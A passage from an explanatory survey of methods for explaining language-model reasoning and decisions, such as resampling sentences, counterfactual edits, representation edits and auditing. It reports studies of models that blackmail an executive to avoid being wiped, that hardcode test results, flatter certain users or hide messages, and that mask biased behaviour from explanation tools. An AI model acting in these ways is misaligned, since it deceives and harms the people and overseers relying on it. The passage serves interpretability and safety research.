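One of their problems asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, without a zero in front. In sentence 13, it proposed working out the number's decimal value instead, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Suppose the rollouts had given these answers (the shares are invented):

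| Final answer | With sentence 13 | With a different sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80% | 40% |
| 20 | 15% | 55% |
| Other | 5% | 5% |

The importance is 0.40 ln(0.40/0.80) + 0.55 ln(0.55/0.15) = 0.44. If 60 of the 100 replacements had been near-copies that led to the same answers as the original, including them would have lowered the score to 0.08. In the real trace, sentence 13 had the highest counterfactual importance, but the forced answers did not reveal its importance.

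The near-copies are the model's own rewordings, so an investigator could also use them as a paraphrase baseline and check that they don't change the answers.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect piece of reasoning for each. These 20 texts averaged 144 sentences. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function, such as planning, recalling a fact or calculating.

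Sentences that stated a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back over earlier work, had the highest counterfactual importance. Calculations and recalled facts scored lower, although calculations were the most common type, at about a third of all sentences. When importance was measured with forced answers, calculations scored highest. These results are consistent if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow. The model would then do those calculations in nearly every rollout, even though it can't give the answer until it has done them.

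An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar ranking. But both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested on the same ten problems, so the results are limited evidence about reasoning in general. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* repeated the resampling on legal reasoning and found that the most important sentences there mainly recalled facts. That seems plausible, since a legal judgement may depend more on which facts come up than on the order of the steps.

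#### Agreement with attention

The researchers also looked for important sentences by examining the model's attention. Some of its attention heads, the components that each compute their own set of attention weights, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. For comparison, the researchers used resampling to measure how much each sentence changed the chance of later sentences appearing. In a problem about page numbers, for example, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 39 percentage points.

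Sentences that received more attention from these heads also tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22. In a second test, the researchers blocked all attention to one sentence and recorded how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the resampling results, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these figures substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlations were positive in nearly all 20 texts, so the agreement is probably real, but it is much too weak for one method to replace the other. For example, sentences that check earlier work received a lot of attention but had low counterfactual importance.

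### A score with a direction

KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. It can also be large when the share of correct answers stays the same. If removing a sentence left the share of "19" at 50% but changed "20" from 40% to 10% and "18" from 10% to 40%, the importance would be 0.42, almost the same as in the example above.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, raise both objections and propose a simpler score, borrowed from reinforcement learning, which they call advantage:

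$$\text{advantage} = \Pr(\text{original answer} \mid \text{step included}) - \Pr(\text{original answer} \mid \text{resampled from before the step})$$

In the example with the table, if the original answer was 19 and 60 of the replacements were near-copies, the advantage would be 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16. The advantage does not filter out similar sentences, so a step that the model would nearly always write gets a score near zero. In an example from Du and colleagues, a model evaluates a logical expression correctly whenever it resamples. The step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have written it anyway. Counterfactual importance measures the effect of writing something else there, which is closer to the usual meaning of a counterfactual. But in this case there would be almost no different sentences to measure it with.

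Du and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per step and counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps qualified with extended reasoning off, and a smaller share qualified with it on.

The ranking was partly different too. With extended reasoning on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential in responses that ended correctly. With it off, doubts and checks were. Doubts ranked high in both papers, but planning did not. The missing filter is unlikely to explain why calculations did better. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampled calculations tend to resemble the originals, so omitting the filter should reduce their advantage. The two rankings aren't directly comparable, though, because Du and colleagues used a much smaller model and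 counted large effects instead of averaging a divergence.

### Content that comes back

A model can restate an idea a few sentences after an investigator removes it. If the investigator replaces "Kyle's affair gives me leverage" with another sentence and the model then mentions the affair again, the outcome may not change, even if the idea was essential to it.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly. They look for the closest match to the removed sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, they cut the text there and resample again, until the content stays away. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a stricter importance score, using only rollouts in which nothing similar appears at position *i* or anywhere after it:

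$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

They tested this on a fictional scenario from the AI company Anthropic. The model acts as an email assistant called Alex and reads that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. For each of four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence.

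The original score was roughly the same for every type of sentence. Under the stricter score, plans scored higher than other types. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect, scoring about 0.001 to 0.003. These statements were also the easiest to remove, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues conclude that they look more like rationalisations than causes of the blackmail.

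Plans score higher than other sentences partly because of how the stricter score is defined. In an invented example, the model blackmails Kyle in 90% of rollouts that contain the plan to threaten him, in 75% after the plan is replaced once, and in 5% when the plan never returns. A model that never writes anything like "threaten to expose the affair" will rarely make that threat. We can therefore use the stricter score to confirm that the plan comes before the act, but not to learn why the model made the plan.

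The result for self-preservation has a different weakness. The prompt already describes the planned wipe and instructs Alex to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". Repeating this motive in the reasoning may therefore have no effect. Removing the wipe from the emails would test the motive more directly than removing a sentence about it from the reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models.

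### Resampled sentences and handwritten ones

Many earlier researchers tested a model's reasoning by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such insertions with resampling. They tried to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that did things such as express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest an alternative. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different context. For resampling, they had the model write many candidates at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

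The first three kinds of insertion changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how the text continued immediately after an insertion. In the remaining cases, the text acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued with the same plan.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: ignored | Maths: plan changed |
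|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, a handwritten sentence changed the immediate plan almost as often as a resampled one, so the larger difference in final outcomes must have come from how the reasoning continued. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Their claim that handwritten edits understate the effect of reasoning is therefore well supported for the two decision scenarios but isn't a general rule.

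Resampled sentences may also work better than handwritten ones because they are more specific. The model wrote "However, that's speculative" just after proposing a far-fetched scheme, so the sentence is an objection to that scheme, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. A fairer comparison would use equally specific handwritten objections.

### Few different samples, and many rollouts

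With 100 rollouts on each side, the share of one answer can differ by up to 14 percentage points by chance. If an investigator tests 144 sentences separately at the 5% level, about seven will seem to matter even if none does. Du and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that the probability of the answer stays constant between jumps. This lets them pool rollouts from neighbouring steps and look for the jumps.

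Counterfactual importance is noisier because it discards replacements that nearly copy the original sentence, which leaves fewer rollouts. Bogdan and colleagues warn that it becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten different sentences. With ten rollouts, an estimated share of 50% has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. The noise also pushes the score upwards, because KL divergence can't be negative. If there are three possible answers and the sentence has no effect on them, comparing ten rollouts with a hundred gives an average score of about 0.11 instead of zero. If only ten of 100 replacements differ from the original, those ten are unusual for the model at that point, which brings back a mild form of the out-of-distribution problem.

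The results also depend on which replacement sentences count as different. Bogdan and colleagues set the similarity threshold at 0.8 because that was the median similarity between removed and resampled sentences, so half of all replacements count as different by definition. The same rule would give a different threshold on another dataset. The encodings may also miss important differences between calculations, since "So that's 20 bits" and "So that's 19 bits" share nearly all their words.

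Macar and colleagues say the method's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. Resampling every sentence of a 144-sentence text 100 times takes about 14,400 rollouts. For a text of average length (4,208 tokens), this means generating around 30 million tokens to explain one answer.

They used far fewer rollouts per text in a study of how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. For each résumé and version of the applicant's name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. The averages show the usual effect of a type of sentence, but not its effect in any one text.

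Another option is to score the existing text instead of generating new text. AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), removes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the model's existing later sentences become. The number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of sentences. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and removing sentences can leave gaps that the model would never have written. It is also narrower than resampling, because it identifies which sentences made this particular text likely but not what the model would otherwise have concluded. In the paper's tests, AttriCoT was more faithful than the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, but the paper does not compare it with resampling.

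### When a sentence changes the answer without giving the reason

In the résumé study, nearly every text containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" gives no reason for either decision, yet it raised the rate of yes by 7.5 points for one résumé, probably because it directed the later reasoning back to the fact that the decision was only about an interview.

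A sentence can even make the model less likely to give the answer that the sentence supports. Macar and colleagues report that describing a candidate as overqualified made the model more likely to answer no, and "So maybe he's too senior" did lower the rate of yes by 2.7 points for one résumé. But for four others, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points. These effects are small and could be noise. They could also be real, because resampling compares a sentence with whatever else the model might have written there, and a sentence hedged with "maybe" may lower the rate of yes less than the alternatives do.

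The real cause may also be missing from the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. They selected 40 texts in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint also made the word "Wait" 30% less frequent. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. Searching for the single most important sentence would reveal little here and would miss the hint. A follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, transplanted the same texts into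 two smaller models and reports that the bias carries over.

Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. In their example, the hint made the answer almost certain from the start, so no later sentence could make it much more likely. The two findings are compatible, because a hint can determine the answer while it is in the prompt and also leave a bias in the text that affects the model after the hint is removed.

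Other researchers also found that much of the reasoning comes after the answer is settled. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often switch to a stable, confident answer in a single step, and that later steps leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) interrupts models at several points in their reasoning about whether to refuse a request, samples eight final responses from each point, and concludes that this reasoning mostly rationalises a decision after the fact. Both studies read the answer out early, so the objection to forced answers also applies to them, although it matters less once the answer has stopped changing.

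Readers can't reliably pick out the consequential steps from the text either. In one geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two similar sentences about a possible error in the model's reasoning. The first had no effect, and the second raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. They asked language models to find such steps, and on familiar types of problem the best one reached only one ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of the possible score on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20% on correct ones. The score on wrong responses may be inflated, because the consequential step in them is often just the sentence that states the answer.

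## What queries alone cannot establish

Resampling, like most of the methods before it, changes some text and compares the outputs. Better edits and more queries make these comparisons more reliable, but some questions about a model cannot be answered from its inputs and outputs alone.

### The same outputs from different computations

Suppose two programs label reviews using the same list of positive and negative words. One counts the words of each kind and labels the review "positive" if there are more positive words than negative ones. The other crosses out one positive and one negative word at a time until one kind runs out, then labels the review "positive" if any positive words remain. Both programs give the same label to every possible review, so every counterfactual edit has the same effect on both. No number of queries would show which program counts the words and which crosses them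 out.

Queries can support a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "replacing 'great' with 'awful' flips this label", but not a claim about its mechanism, such as "the model keeps a count".

Many people need to know only how a system behaves. A loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval can use that fact regardless of how the bank's system computes its decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum an auditor needs, partly because the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's actual behaviour. But that guarantee covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

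The mechanism matters more when someone wants to predict the response to other inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit stays at zero until its input exceeds the highest value any benchmark prompt produces, so the altered models make the same decisions as the originals on every benchmark prompt. Unlike the two word-counting programs, an altered model might differ from its original on some other prompt, but an investigator who used only the benchmark would not detect this.

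### What a finite number of queries leaves open

Suppose an investigator generates 300 random variants of a review and none of them flips the label. If a share *p* of all the variants from this generator would flip it, the chance of seeing no flip in 300 independent draws is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

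So the flip rate could still be about 1%. Lowering this upper bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 variants. If many variants are near-copies, they aren't independent, and the true bound is higher.

The bound also applies only to the texts this generator produces, in the proportions it produces them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. If one in 10,000 generated prompts came from a user who claimed to work at Anthropic, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including such a prompt.

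An automated investigator with ordinary chat access rarely found this behaviour. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The tool helped because the model produced users who said they were from Anthropic. Changing the source of prompts helped far more here than adding prompts from the old source would have.

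#### Estimating faithfulness from a sample

Measuring an explanation's faithfulness also requires a sample of inputs. One measure Dasgupta and colleagues propose is consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. To estimate it, they count, for each sampled input, how many of the others with the same explanation share its prediction. If no other sampled input has the same explanation, the input counts as zero.

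This can make a perfectly consistent explanation look completely inconsistent. In one test on film reviews, the explanation highlighted every word. Its true consistency was 1, because two reviews with identical words must get the same label, but the estimate was 0 because no two sampled reviews were identical. Highlighting only the word with the largest weight in the model gave an estimate of 0.69, although half of these explanations were also unique.

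The sample therefore has to grow with the number of different explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most *ε* if the number of inputs *n* satisfies

$$n \ge K \cdot \frac{12}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

where *K* is the number of different explanations. With 100 explanations and a typical error of 0.1 (*ε* = 0.01), this comes to about 680,000 inputs. The guarantee covers the worst case, and real estimates can need far fewer. For a decision tree with 2,048 possible explanations and a true consistency of 1, a sample of 4,300 was enough for an estimate of 0.9.

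Counterfactual edits are hard to evaluate this way because each explanation is a whole altered text, and two reviews will almost never share one. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that, when there are infinitely many possible inputs, two explanation methods can look the same on every finite sample even when one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. For example, a method might give the same explanation to pairs of inputs with opposite labels, but a random sample would practically never contain both members of a pair.

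Investigators can avoid this problem by grouping similar explanations, such as all edits that remove praise of the food. Grouping similar SHAP scores on census data raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to 0.95. But the 0.95 describes the groups, and a person who receives one particular edit may want to know about that edit.

### Why the smallest edit is hard to certify

Anyone who presents an edit as the closest counterfactual implies that every text nearer to the original keeps the original label. Suppose a program flips the label of a 20-token sentence by replacing three tokens, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. If distance is the number of replaced tokens, the edit is minimal only if no replacement of one or two tokens flips the label. There are about a million ways to replace one token, which an investigator could test. The number of ways to replace two is

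$$\binom{20}{2} \times 49{,}999^2 = 190 \times 49{,}999^2 \approx 4.75 \times 10^{11}$$

Testing all of the roughly 475 billion two-token edits at 1,000 queries per second would take about 15 years. Sampling can't prove that a longer edit is minimal either. If 300 random two-token edits all leave the label unchanged, up to 1% of the rest, or 4.75 billion edits, could still flip it. Any one of these would disprove the claim, just as RELITC's shorter edits showed that many of MiCE's were not minimal.

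Most of these candidates are nonsense, so a narrower claim may be enough. If the investigator lists 50 sensible replacements for each token, testing all 475,000 two-token edits takes about eight minutes at the same speed. They can then say that no smaller edit *from the list* flips the label. Alternatively, they could claim only that all three replacements are necessary, which they can check with six queries by restoring the original tokens one or two at a time. Proving that an edit is the smallest possible is practical only where someone can list every input, as with the small tables of people and houses.

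Access to a model's internals helps if the model is simple enough. When a classifier adds up one weight per token, anyone with the weights can calculate the best replacement at each position and find the smallest edit that flips the label without a search. A neural network's weights provide no such shortcut, and its gradient can be zero for redundant words that together determine the label.

### Inputs that look artificial

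An explanation based on altered inputs depends on the model treating them like ordinary ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built classifiers that relied entirely on race or gender for real records but behaved differently on the artificial records that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then mostly pointed to harmless features, though LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

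These experiments used tables of data about defendants, communities and loan applicants, so they don't show how easy it would be to do the same with text. But text models can also behave differently depending on the kind of input they receive. In one AuditBench behaviour, a model inserts hidden messages about AI welfare only when a request appears to be for synthetic data. Altered prompts that don't look like such requests would not reveal this behaviour. An honest developer's model may also respond oddly to broken sentences because they differ from its training data.

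Fluent variants solve only part of this problem. In Slack and colleagues' experiments, the deception failed when the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish altered records from real ones, and both methods then identified race as the most important feature. *SHLIME* (2025) reports that LIME's altered records are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. Fluency removes the most obvious sign of artificial text, but others can remain. For example, Polyjuice's sentences were more predictable to GPT-2 than real film reviews.

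An investigator could train a separate classifier to distinguish the variants from real texts. If it succeeds, the model under study might be able to tell them apart too. Failure is weaker evidence that the model cannot, because a large language model may detect differences that a small classifier misses.

Using only real texts avoids the problem of artificial ones. To estimate how bad service affects the model's label, an investigator can compare a review with another that expresses the same opinions about everything except the service. But the two reviews also differ in many other ways, so a single pair provides little evidence of why the model labelled one particular review as it did.

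### Editing the representation instead of the text

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than queries. With access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, they can carry out stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Internal access also allows another kind of counterfactual, in which the investigator changes the numbers that represent the text inside the model rather than the text itself.

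In *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) changed a concept such as gender in BERT's representation of a text. BERT turns the text into a list of numbers *x*, and a simple classifier predicts a label from that list. To change the concept, they split *x* into two parts. One part, *x*<sup>∥</sup>, lies along the directions in which the numbers vary with gender across the training texts. The other part, *x*<sup>⊥</sup>, contains the rest, and no linear formula can predict gender from it better than a constant guess.

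They keep *x*<sup>⊥</sup> and replace *x*<sup>∥</sup> with a typical value for texts of the desired gender *z*:

$$x^{\parallel}_{\text{new}} = W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z)$$

A linear regression on real texts with gender *z* gives *W* and *b*. Suppose each part of the representation is a single number, and a biography of a man has *x*<sup>⊥</sup> = 1 and *x*<sup>∥</sup> = −1.7. If the regression for biographies of women gives *x*<sup>∥</sup> = 2 + 0.5*x*<sup>⊥</sup>, the counterfactual representation keeps *x*<sup>⊥</sup> at 1 and changes *x*<sup>∥</sup> from −1.7 to 2.5. The investigator then runs the classifier on the new representation.

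Lemberger and Saillenfest acknowledge that the linearity assumption is strong. If BERT also encodes gender nonlinearly, some gender information will remain in *x*<sup>⊥</sup>.

#### Checking against edited texts

The researchers tested the method on generated short texts about a person's mood, in which they could change the gender or race by replacing, for example, "Heidi" with "Hugh" and "her" with "him". They then compared the classifier's prediction for the edited text with its prediction for the counterfactual representation. When mood was unrelated to gender or race in the training data, the two predictions matched in about 83% of cases. The match rate fell to 72% when the researchers made most of the joyful training texts about women, and to 74% when they made most of them about African Americans. The method was less accurate for the biased classifiers, which an investigator would most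 want to explain.

The two kinds of edit also gave different estimates of the size of the effect. When mood was unrelated to gender in training, changing the gender in the text moved an average of 0.159 of the classifier's probability between moods, while changing it in the representation moved 0.013. A likely reason is that the text edit also changes the name, and the classifier may respond to the names themselves. The smaller figure may then be the better estimate of the effect of gender, although the larger one correctly measures the effect of editing the text.

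The researchers also used the human-edited restaurant reviews from CEBaB. The table shows how much the predicted rating, from one to five stars, changes on average when the opinion of one aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Edited text | Edited representation |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.83 | 2.15 |
| Service | 1.36 | 2.02 |
| Ambiance | 1.24 | 1.73 |
| Noise | 0.73 | 0.53 |

The method overestimated the effect of service by almost half, but it ranked the four aspects correctly. It was therefore order-faithful in this case, meaning that it ranked one concept above another only if the first had a larger true effect.

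The results for individual reviews were weaker. One score, where lower is better, measured whether the estimated effect pointed in the right direction. Random guesses scored 1.00, the edited representations 0.87, and choosing a similar real review 0.83. The edited representations estimated the size of the effect better than the real reviews did. These results support using the method to compare average effects, but not to explain one customer's rating.

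The method can also cover changes that are hard to make in a text. Swapping the pronouns in a biography leaves other details related to gender, such as the subject's interests. Lemberger and Saillenfest instead changed the gender in the representations of real biographies. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier labelled correctly after this change, it had originally labelled 38% as architects.

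### States that no text would produce

Edited representations can be artificial too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model represents each text by two numbers, and real texts only produce points on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. The researchers found that three common methods of changing representations also produced artificial representations in real language models.

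An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect the rest of the model. But if it activates a pathway that ordinary texts never use, the result is misleading, because the model may give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones, but they describe this as an initial step.

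Lemberger and Saillenfest's regression keeps the altered representation close to the average for real texts, but an average of representations may not match any actual text. Comparing the results with edited texts is a good check, but it is impossible when no sensible edit exists, which is when the method would be most useful.

Liu and Chen planted their pathways to test whether investigators can detect this kind of error. In one task, a model completed sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". The researchers altered the model's internal state to change the answer, then checked whether the change still happened with the planted pathways switched off. If it did not, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

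Two common measures of how far an altered state is from natural ones failed to identify these cases. On the pronoun task, they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the misleading states tended to be closer to natural ones. A better test forces each unit later in the model to stay within its usual range and measures how much of the answer disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside that range. When only the combination of values was unusual, its scores on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

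In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one type of search, which was designed to avoid the directions that the model normally uses to choose between "is" and "are". These cases are only possible errors, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. The check can also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

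### Audits with and without internal access

Internal access makes more experiments possible, but investigators don't always learn more with it. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, different tools for finding hidden behaviours in their models. An attempt counted as successful if any of up to ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three worked by generating many different prompts.

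None of these three tools reads the model's activations, but they all need more access than an ordinary chat service provides. They let the investigator start the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text without the chat format.

The tools that used the model's internals helped with some models and hindered with others. Averaged over five such tools, the success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) also found that prompt-based methods worked best, although methods that used the model's internals helped too.

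Some of the failures came from how the investigator used the evidence. One model had been trained to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. An internal tool detected features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and code and did not find the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same information.

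In both comparisons, the investigator had to identify a behaviour or a secret, so the results don't show how well internal access supports claims about mechanism. Researchers had also deliberately fine-tuned the models, and behaviour trained this way may leave clearer internal traces than behaviour that develops during ordinary training. The hardest AuditBench models were those trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.
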